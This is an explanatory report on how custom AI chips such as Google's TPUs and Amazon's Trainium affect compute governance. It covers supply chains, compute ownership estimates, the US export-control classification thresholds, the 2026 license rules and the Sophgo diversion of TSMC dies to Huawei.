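# Custom AI chips and the oversight of computing power

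## How computing power is governed, and what a custom chip changes

Compute governance means steering or restricting artificial intelligence through the chips it needs. Compute is computing power, measured either as a rate (operations per second) or as a total (all the operations in a training run). Governments practise compute governance when they license chip exports, ask cloud companies who their customers are, or base legal duties on the amount of compute used to train a model. Researchers have proposed going further, with chip registers and checks built into the hardware.

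AI chips are accelerators, processors designed for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. They are called merchant chips because Nvidia sells them to any lawful buyer, and most methods of compute governance were developed around them. A custom chip is an accelerator that one firm designs or commissions mainly for its own data centers, models or cloud customers. Google has had its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for about a decade. Amazon followed with Trainium, and Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also have custom chip programs. Custom chips now supply too much of the world's compute for overseers to treat them as an exception. They also go through fewer sales than Nvidia's chips before reaching their users, and outside parties hold fewer records of them.

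### Why chips are a point of control

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing AI through computing power, though they credit Tim Hwang with outlining it in 2018. They identify data, algorithms and computing power as the three technical inputs to AI. Data and algorithms are information, and once they are public, copies cost almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to govern in several ways.

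Large collections of chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. Each server holds eight chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers need more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A load of that size requires an industrial building, a power connection and permits. But an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and a developer could spread training over many smaller sites. Even when a data center is in plain view, outsiders can learn little about the models inside it unless the owner tells them.

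Chips are also easy to withhold, since whoever has one can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. A chip's throughput is limited, so one user's computation leaves less for others. Export controls depend on the ability to withhold chips. They can stop a chip from reaching a foreign laboratory, but the laboratory can still use any published algorithm.

Computing power is easier to count than alternatives such as the talent of a research team, for which nobody has a comparable measure. An overseer can multiply the number of chips by their operations per second, look at their memory and the speed of the links between them, and set a threshold on the result.

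Finally, few firms make advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had more than 90% of data center GPU design, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. A government with influence over a handful of companies could therefore reach most of the industry.

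Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that reporting duties can expose private data and trade secrets, that control over compute can concentrate power, and that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

Much of this argument also applies to custom chips. A hall full of TPUs needs an industrial power supply too, and the chips come from the same Taiwanese factories. Custom chips differ in how they are designed and sold. In 2024, the argument could be based on one dominant company that dealt with its customers at arm's length.

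### From designer to user

Nvidia designs its GPUs but has no chip factory, so it sends the designs to TSMC, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips for other firms). A packager then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory and tests the result. TSMC has its own packaging process for leading accelerators, called CoWoS. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), packaging capacity now limits output more than wafer production does. Nvidia has secured roughly 60% of that packaging capacity.

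Nvidia then sells the chip. The buyer can be a server maker rather than the company that will run the chip, according to *AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The server maker builds the GPU into a machine and sells the machine to, for example, a cloud company. The cloud company installs it, which can take weeks or months, and rents it to an AI developer, so the company using the chip is not the one that owns it.

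Google sets the TPU's architecture. Broadcom, an American chip company that acts here as a design-services firm, helps turn each architecture into a design that a foundry can manufacture, and has worked with Google on seven generations of TPU since 2014. MediaTek of Taiwan helped develop Ironwood, the seventh generation, and Google has held talks with Marvell as a possible third partner, as The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports. Broadcom and MediaTek also book the production, and TrendForce, a market research company, relays supply-chain reports that both are raising the wafer capacity they reserve.

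TSMC makes the TPU, which depends on the same kind of packaging as the GPU. Broadcom supplies the chip to Google, which usually does not resell it. Google installs the chips in data centers, links up to 9,216 of them in one "superpod", and decides whose work they run. Amazon keeps even more of the process inside the company. According to Epoch AI, its subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with support from Marvell and Alchip.

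| Step | Nvidia GPU | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia holds the design | Google shares the design with Broadcom or MediaTek |
| Foundry and packaging | TSMC has production records under Nvidia's orders | TSMC has production records under the design-services firm's orders |
| Sale of the chip | Nvidia sells to a server maker or other customer; both have invoices | Broadcom sells to Google; both have invoices |
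| Server | The server maker sells the finished machine to an operator; both have invoices | The machine is Google's from the start, with no sale to another operator |
| Data center | The operator owns the chip and knows where it is | Google owns the chip and knows where it is |
| Use | The operator knows who rents the chip; the customer knows what it runs | The same if Google rents the chip out; otherwise Google alone knows |

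An investigator tracing Nvidia chips can compare the invoices of Nvidia, the server maker and the operator, three companies with separate interests. For Google's TPU, the investigator can compare only Broadcom's records with Google's, and all records after delivery are Google's own. Broadcom's sale to Google is still important to outsiders, because Epoch AI infers Google's spending on TPUs partly from what Broadcom tells investors.

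Most custom AI chips pass through a small group of design-services firms that Nvidia's chips bypass. Broadcom and Marvell together have roughly 95% of the market for co-designing custom AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom's confirmed customers include OpenAI, Meta, Fujitsu and ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. More companies now have their own accelerators, but most of them rely on the same two firms and then the same foundry. Co-design also makes it less obvious who designed a given chip, which matters because US rules for foundries depend on who the designer is.

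### Chips kept, rented out or placed elsewhere

What an overseer can learn about a custom chip depends heavily on what the designer does with it after delivery.

The designer may keep the chip for its own models and products. Meta, for example, has deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips to run finished models (inference) across Facebook and Instagram. These chips involve no customers or rental contracts, so any account of the work they do has to come from Meta.

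The designer may instead rent the chip out through its cloud. The hardware stays in the designer's building, and the customer sends it work over a network. Both companies then know something about the same chip, so an overseer has a second company to ask. At Project Rainier, an Amazon site in Indiana, about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running for the AI developer Anthropic by October 2025. This arrangement is common at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A designer can also switch a chip from work on its own model to work on a customer's, or back, without a shipment or sale, so a count based on shipments or sales would miss the change.

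Lastly, the designer may sell or lease chips for use in other firms' buildings. This is the newest arrangement for TPUs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, began delivering TPU systems to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026, as its finance chief says in Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. One customer can use two arrangements at once. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, splits Anthropic's commitment to more than a million TPUs into about 400,000 bought directly and 600,000 rented through Google's cloud. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing also includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, according to Parekh's *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (2026). Under a lease, one company owns the chip and another uses it, and the building may belong to a third.

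Placing TPUs in data centers outside Google makes them more like merchant chips and raises the same questions about where chips are shipped and located. An overseer therefore can't reliably judge how visible a chip is from the label "custom" alone, and also needs to know the arrangement under which it is deployed.

### The size of the shift

Chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to be a useful measure, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is approximate and ignores memory and software.

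Google is the largest owner of AI compute in the world, with around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The world total would then be near 20 million, with Google's TPUs alone close to a fifth of it.

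Amazon's share is smaller. Epoch AI is fairly confident that more than 2 million Trainium2 chips shipped in 2024 and 2025. Each is equivalent to about 0.67 of an H100, so 2 million equal about 1.35 million H100s, or about 7% of the same world total. Nvidia's chips still account for over 60%. This share is not comparable with the 90% that Sastry and colleagues gave, which covered only GPUs and so excluded TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute, excluding smuggled chips. All these figures are estimates based on company accounts, disclosures and analysts' reports, and none is backed by an official register.

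Shipments of custom chips have grown quickly since then. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Compute rose faster than the number of chips because newer models are more powerful, which raised the average TPU from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5. The quarter's shipments equaled about half the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. One quarter is thin evidence for a trend, especially when a new generation is coming into production. For all AI chips together, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that quarterly sales of compute take nine months to double.

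Forecasts of TPU numbers are of limited help because they differ fivefold, even though the chip has essentially one maker. For 2028, TrendForce relays a figure of 7 million TPUs, while The Next Web reports a Google projection of more than 35 million. TechSpot reports an estimate from the financial firm Fubon of 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by that year, compared with 12.4 million Nvidia data center GPUs. Some of the gap arises because the forecasts date from different months and do not all count the same thing.

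Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer custom chips than Google and Amazon, so Epoch AI leaves theirs out of its count.

- OpenAI has a 10-gigawatt agreement with Broadcom. In late October 2026 Parekh, citing Reuters, wrote that the first chips were due to enter service by the end of the year. OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs.
- Meta announced four further generations of MTIA in March 2026, for deployment through 2027. It still relies on Nvidia to train its most advanced models.
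- Microsoft began deploying its Maia 200 in January 2026, and by May the chip was running OpenAI models and Microsoft's Copilot. Its predecessor, Maia 100, never carried production AI services at scale.

### Attestation

Invoices and inventories can be wrong, so several proposals for oversight rely on evidence from the chip itself. Attestation is a statement about a chip's identity or software, signed with a secret key inside the chip. During production, the manufacturer stores this key where ordinary software cannot read it and issues a certificate for a matching public key. To check the chip, an outsider sends it a new random number. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint together with the random number. The outsider uses the public key to verify the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of approved software. Because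 the random number is new each time, the operator cannot replay an old answer.

A valid reply is good evidence that a genuine chip from that manufacturer has loaded that software. It does not show where the chip is or what the user is computing, unless the software reports those things. Relying on the reply also means trusting whoever installed the key. Nvidia can vouch for a GPU that another company owns and operates. But when Google keeps a TPU for its own models, it vouches for a chip that it also owns, runs and writes the software for, so an outsider would need some further reason to believe the reply.

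### Fewer owners to watch, or less to see

Expectations differ on whether custom chips will make oversight easier or harder. The optimistic view is that they leave an authority with fewer owners to watch. According to Epoch AI, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An authority can realistically inspect five companies, but not every buyer of a GPU. A TPU that goes from Broadcom to Google and stays there also never passes through a reseller who might divert it. Merchant chips do get diverted. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024.

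But custom chips explain only part of this concentration. TPUs and Trainium make up a little over a quarter of world compute, well under half of what the five companies hold. Outside Google, most of the five companies' compute still comes from Nvidia. The list of owners may also grow. According to Millward (2026) in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming hyperscalers, the industry's term for the largest data center operators.

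The pessimistic expectation is that outsiders will know less about who uses how much computing power. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 illustrate the problem. They put Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or a fifth to a half of the computing power Google owned. The range is wide because Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other products. The range for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, is only 551,000 to 700,000.

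This uncertainty seems to come mainly from a laboratory's position inside a large company with many other uses for the same chips, rather than from the TPU. The range for Meta's laboratory is proportionally even wider, although Meta trains its leading models on Nvidia hardware. A custom chip adds to the uncertainty by removing most of the outside sellers whose records might narrow the range.

Both expectations could be right, for different overseers. A US agency with the legal power to demand Google's records would benefit from so much compute being in one place. A foreign government or an independent researcher has no such power and must rely on satellite images, Broadcom's accounts and whatever Google decides to publish.

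## Deciding whether a custom chip is controlled and when moving it needs a license

The US agency with the most direct power over AI chips is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its rules cover merchant and custom chips alike. Whether moving a chip requires a license depends on how powerful it is, where it is going and who will receive it. To move a chip abroad, a company therefore has to classify it first and then look up the rules for its destination. Companies normally classify their own products, though they can ask BIS for a ruling.

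### The performance test

Every item on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, which BIS created in October 2022. The first version covered a chip only if it combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links, in China. BIS found that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as controlled ones for training AI models, and in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) it dropped link speed from the test and adopted the measures in use today.

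The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The regulation's formula for this is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS counts multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Chipmakers usually count each step as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of two to match how ordinary data sheets count them.

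Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has the same TPP as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts. The calculation leaves out the speed gained from sparsity, a technique that skips zeros in the data, although makers often include it in their advertised figures.

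The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's dies in square millimeters. (Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area, which takes in all leading processors.) A data center chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry, if it has either

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

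Some weaker or less dense chips fall under a second tier, 3A090.b, which starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The 2023 rule let exporters ship some of these chips after notifying BIS, without a full license.

The density measure keeps a designer from evading the TPP limit by splitting one large processor into several small ones, each below 4,800, that the buyer could link together again. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 now needs more than 811 square millimeters of die (4,800 ÷ 5.92) to stay out of 3A090.a. That is close to the largest die that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, so the designer would be paying for a very large chip with mediocre performance.

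Google's TPU v4, an older custom chip, meets the test for 3A090.a because of its density, even though its TPP is below the main threshold. Google gives its peak performance as 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP 4,400. Google also gives the die area as under 600 square millimeters, so the density is above 7.3.

Entry 3A090 can cover custom chips as well as GPUs. A note to the entry lists the kinds of processor it covers, including tensor processing units, neural processors and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), the industry's usual name for custom chips.

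### The sums for three current chips

The table applies the formula to one merchant chip and two custom ones, using the peak rates and memory speeds that Nvidia, Google and Amazon publish.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 4,800 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 | 36,912 | 7.7 | about 7,370 |
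| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 | 20,160 | 4.2 | 4,900 |

All three are far above 4,800, so classifying them doesn't require their die areas. The memory figures don't affect classification under 3A090, but they matter for exports to China.

Using the wrong performance figure can roughly double or halve a chip's calculated TPP. Nvidia's headline figure for the H200, 3,958 trillion operations per second, assumes sparsity and would double the TPP to almost 31,700. For Trainium3, using only the peak 16-bit rate of about 671 trillion operations per second would give a TPP of about 10,700, roughly half the correct value.

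### Chips with no data sheet and no market

The legal test uses a chip's theoretical peak performance, whether or not the maker has published it, but outsiders depend on published figures to apply the test. Nvidia has to tell customers what they are buying, and those customers run their own measurements and complain if the chips fall short. A company that keeps its chip for itself has no buyers to inform, so it can publish a full specification, a few favorable figures or nothing.

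Google's public specification for the TPU v5e doesn't give enough information to classify the chip. It lists 197 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the TPP is about 3,150. Because that is below 4,800, the classification depends on density, but the specification leaves out the die area. If the dies cover less than about 532 square millimeters, the chip belongs in 3A090.a. If they are larger, it probably belongs in 3A090.b. Google knows the area and BIS can demand it, but a researcher or a foreign government has to estimate it from photographs or analysts' reports.

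In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS acknowledged that a chip's performance can be difficult to judge from its design file and that designers seeking to evade the controls may misstate it. BIS therefore made foundries presume that many advanced chips are controlled unless specified evidence shows otherwise.

The words "designed or marketed" create a second difficulty. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside 3A090 if they are not designed or marketed for use in data centers. For a merchant chip, the seller's brochures and customer list are good evidence of this, but a custom chip may have neither.

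The rule covers chips designed or marketed for data centers, so a chip can be controlled even if it is never marketed. Meta built its second MTIA accelerator for its own data centers and did not put it on sale. Meta gives the chip's peak as 354 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of about 420 square millimeters, for a TPP of 2,832 and a density of 6.7, which meets the test for 3A090.a. Meta described the chip's purpose publicly, but if a company had never described a mid-sized processor, the evidence of its purpose would be in internal documents.

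The phrase "designed or marketed" is open to dispute mainly for smaller chips used to run finished models. Any chip with a TPP above 4,800 falls under 3A090 whatever its purpose, and the custom chips that matter most for training large models are well above that threshold.

Both kinds of chip can be designed to fall just below the threshold. Nvidia's H20, which it made for China, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both starting points of 3A090.b. The US government imposed a separate license requirement on it in 2025. A custom chip designer could do the same, and its engineers could also write the software and build the network needed to make many weak chips work together. The test applies to each chip separately, so it does not count the links that join thousands of Ironwood chips in one superpod.

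### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Ironwood chips in Taiwan, and they can go to a data center in a third country without entering the United States. US law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces, to certain foreign goods made with American technology.

BIS explains that an advanced chip can come under the rule in two ways. It can be the direct product of specified technology or software that US export rules already cover, or it can be made in a plant that is a direct product of such technology or has a major component that is. A single machine can count as a major component if it is essential to production. TSMC's production lines contain equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so the rule covers Ironwood even if it is manufactured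 entirely in Taiwan.

The designer's nationality makes no difference at this stage. A chip that a European or Chinese company commissions from TSMC comes under US jurisdiction in the same way as Google's. This matters more as more companies design their own accelerators, because BIS does not need authority over each designer as long as the factories use American tools. BIS described chips above the 3A090 thresholds as extremely challenging to make without US technology. If a foundry managed it, BIS would not have jurisdiction over its chips on this basis.

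The rule now applies worldwide. BIS kept that scope in its rule of November 19, 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But a chip under US jurisdiction does not always need a license to move. A TPU shipped from Taiwan to Google's data center in Ireland is under US jurisdiction, but Ireland is not one of the destinations that require a license.

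### When a company moves its own chips

An export does not require a sale or a change of ownership. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that BIS has long counted physical shipment of hardware out of the United States as an export. Google, for example, would be exporting TPUs if it flew them from an American warehouse to its own data center in Singapore.

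If the TPUs go from Taiwan to Singapore, the move is a reexport, meaning a shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. The rules also cover transfers within a foreign country, which involve a change in the item's use or user. Handing a rack to a local cloud company in Singapore would be such a transfer, but moving it between two Google buildings there ordinarily would not, as long as Google keeps using it for the same purpose.

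A company's internal shipments therefore need a license whenever the destination or recipient requires one. When Nvidia sells merchant chips to a foreign cloud company, both companies have reason to check the paperwork, since either could face penalties. Google's shipments to itself have no second company to notice a mistake, because the same legal department handles both ends. However, there is less doubt about who the recipient is, which is often the hardest thing to establish in a sale through resellers.

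BIS has traditionally not treated it as an export when a foreign customer uses a chip in the United States over a network. However, the November rule limits some rented access at foreign data centers.

### The January 2026 policy on China

China has been the main target of the chip controls since 2022. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced chips there under a presumption of denial, meaning it expected to refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for some chips if the application meets its conditions. Sending those chips to China still requires a license.

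To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives two merchant chips as examples, the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well below both limits, while Ironwood exceeds both. Trainium3, one of the leading custom chips, meets both performance requirements, with a TPP about 4% below the limit and a memory bandwidth similar to the H200's.

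The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped there directly from Taiwan, so an exporter has to bring Taiwanese-made chips to the United States first to qualify. The same presumption still applies to chips for a Chinese company's data center outside China, so ByteDance could have a better chance of getting a license for a data center in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

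The exporter has to certify several further points:

- The United States has enough supply of the chip that exports will not delay American customers' orders.
- Production for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the units shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The recipient will screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.
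- An independent laboratory in the United States will confirm the chip's performance, for which it may test a sample from each batch.

The application must also state how many units have shipped to commercial customers in the United States and explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch. The laboratory test partly makes up for a missing data sheet, because it would give BIS an outside measurement of a custom chip that no ordinary customer had handled. But the laboratory would probably need the designer's software to run the chip at peak performance.

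According to the rule's summary, the chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule on January 15, 2026. This is easy to show for an H200, which companies could buy. Trainium3 had been available since December 2025, but only through Amazon's cloud, where customers could rent time on the chip but not buy one.

The wording of BIS's conditions suggests that a chip offered only as a cloud service would not qualify. The conditions refer to a "product", to units "shipped" and to "customers", which fits selling hardware better than renting out computing time. The 50% limit also supports this reading, because it is based on the number of chips shipped to American customers. If Amazon had shipped 100,000 Trainium3 chips to those customers, it could apply to send up to 50,000 to China and Macau. If it had put every chip in its own data centers, its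 limit would be zero.

There is a reasonable case for the opposite reading. BIS says it wants to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States and to protect American supply. A chip that any American company can rent adds to American supply, and many people would call a cloud service commercially available. The phrase "shipped to customers" may also fit some custom chips better than others. Broadcom ships TPUs to Google, its commercial customer in the United States, so Broadcom could report a large number of units even if only Google could buy the chip. Broadcom could then calculate the 50% limit from that number, but it would still have trouble showing that the chip was on the market.

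The stricter reading seems more likely, but this is an inference from the rule's wording, and BIS would decide when it reviewed an application. Google's move into hardware sales may not help its older chips qualify. Trillium, the TPU generation before Ironwood, has a TPP of about 14,700, well within the ceiling. But Alphabet began delivering TPU systems to customers' data centers only in the second quarter of 2026, after the date by which the chip had to be available.

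### From worldwide caps to a list of destinations

The rules for chips going anywhere other than China have changed direction twice in two years. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for low-risk transactions. Close allies had largely free access, China and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out, and most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import.

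The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted Google and Amazon even when equipping their own data centers. An American cloud company with the broadest authorization could have placed no more than 7% of its total AI computing power in any one country outside the group of close allies. TPUs and Trainium chips would have counted toward the limit alongside Nvidia's GPUs, so BIS would have needed a reliable total of each company's custom chips to enforce it.

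BIS never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) did so on November 19, 2026. The new rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, as Executive Order 14434 requires. It replaced the worldwide license requirement and the country limits with license requirements for particular destinations and recipients.

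- **Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and Macau.** Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns, and D:4 includes Saudi Arabia. Morrison Foerster describes this as a return to the license requirements that applied before the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.** BIS added these five because it sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials.
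- **Companies based in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is based there.** They need a license for advanced chips wherever the data center is.

The five additions matter a great deal to cloud companies. Amazon, for instance, has cloud regions in all five. But BIS excludes from the new requirement any chips going to a company that has its headquarters in the United States or whose ultimate parent does, provided that someone files the necessary reports. The exclusion applies only to the five countries. A few examples show how it works:

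| Shipment | License needed because of the destination or recipient? |
|---|---|
| Google sends TPUs to its own data center in Singapore | No, with reports |
| Microsoft receives Nvidia GPUs at its own data center in Malaysia | No, with reports |
| A Thai cloud company buys TPUs or GPUs for a site in Bangkok | Yes |
| Google sends TPUs to its own data center in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Google sends TPUs to its own data center in Ireland | No |
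| ByteDance receives custom chips at a data center in Ireland | Yes, because its parent is Chinese |

The exporter, reexporter or party making the transfer must report, according to Morrison Foerster. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, says the reports are monthly and the first cycle starts on December 1, 2026.

### Whom the exclusion favors

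The exclusion favors American companies over their foreign competitors. A Singaporean, Japanese or French cloud company that wants to build in Malaysia must apply for a license and wait, while Amazon can install the same number of chips there and only has to report them. Gayed welcomes this as an advantage for American companies in five fast-growing cloud markets. Local operators have reason to disagree, since they bear the burden of a diversion risk that BIS attributes to their whole country.

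BIS can defend the distinction on enforcement grounds. An American parent company has executives, assets and records within reach of US courts, and it would put a large business at risk by diverting chips. But the location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to risk. An American company's chips can still be stolen from a building in Jakarta, and the location of its headquarters does not determine who rents them.

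The benefit depends on who receives the chip, so companies that design their own chips gain no formal advantage. Microsoft's imported Nvidia GPUs qualify just as Google's TPUs do. In practice, though, Google and Amazon send nearly all the custom chips they deploy abroad to their own data centers, so those chips can qualify. Nvidia sells to both American and foreign operators, so some but not all of its customers in the five countries now need licenses.

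The exclusion also gives Google a reason to rent out TPUs rather than sell them. Shipping a rack of TPUs to a Thai company that has bought it requires a license, but Google can bring the same rack into Thailand under the exclusion if it installs the rack in its own data center and rents it to that company. BIS might prefer the rental because an American company keeps physical control of the chips and can cut off a customer, though renting also leaves more of the evidence with Google, the chips' designer.

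A license application lets BIS examine a shipment before it leaves, whereas a reporting requirement lets the company decide whether to ship. When Google ships TPUs to itself, it both files the report and receives the chips. BIS can check the report against customs data, but Broadcom's records may not show which country a TPU went to after Google took delivery.

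## Checking who designed a chip before it is made

A license application usually concerns a chip that already exists, but a foundry sees the chip when it is only a design file and an order for wafers, and can still refuse to make it. This stage is especially useful for overseeing custom chips, because the foundry is one of the few outside companies that handle every unit. Oversight can also fail badly at this stage. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made millions of processor dies for the Chinese company Sophgo, and they ended up in AI processors sold by Huawei.

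### The Sophgo case

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, designs AI processors called Ascend. US restrictions have kept it from ordering advanced chips from TSMC since September 2020. According to Reuters' sources, as relayed by TechSpot, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. Sophgo designs AI chips for specialized tasks, so the order would not have looked strange. TSMC made the dies, the bare pieces of silicon that a packager later joins to memory, and shipped them as Sophgo's own products.

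The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and found a TSMC die in its processor, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. TSMC told the US and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. It also denied having delivered anything to Huawei since September 2020. That may have been accurate according to its invoices, which named Sophgo as the customer. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that a year later TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of a newer processor, the Ascend 910C.

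US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Reuters reported nearly 3 million, and 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* attributes a similar figure to SemiAnalysis and the analyst Lennart Heim. The 910C uses two dies, so 3 million would be enough for 1.5 million processors. A 2026 letter from the US House Select Committee on China values the wafers at roughly $500 million. That is about $170 to $250 a die, far less than the price of a finished AI processor.

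BIS put Sophgo on its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a license to sell it goods under US jurisdiction. TSMC's case has taken longer. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, and twice $500 million is $1 billion. In August 2026 the committee's letter still described the penalty as potential. BIS had already imposed the maximum on the American toolmaker Applied Materials, which agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for sending about $126 million of equipment to SMIC, China's leading foundry, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

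### Why TSMC could not simply look

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its performance, which a foundry learns from its customer. In 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that large accelerators use. It gave no comparable warning sign for smaller designs.

In the preamble to its January 2025 rule, BIS explained why this was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can meet the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order a die just below that number and have an outside packager combine it with others. Even a foundry that does the packaging itself may be barred by contract from analyzing the design file. BIS concluded that a foundry needed facts it could check without the customer's help.

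### The presumption and three ways to overcome it

The foundry due diligence rule, which took effect on January 16, 2025, shifts the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packagers to presume that certain logic chips they want to export fall under 3A090.a and are for data centers, whatever the customer says. The rule covers logic chips, which compute rather than store data, made with a 16/14-nanometer or finer process or with non-planar transistors. These include every leading accelerator, as well as phone processors and many other ordinary chips.

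There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS has vetted the approved designers and lists them by name. An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries. It also has no location or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and it agrees to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
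- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of the packagers on a separate approved list does the packaging and gives the same confirmation. The original list had 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC itself.

If the chip has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion for exports in 2029 or later.

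Alphabet is an approved designer, so TSMC can accept the performance Alphabet states for its less powerful chips. Powerful chips remain controlled even when their designer is approved. Alphabet's Ironwood TPU, for example, still falls under 3A090.a because its actual performance is far above the threshold.

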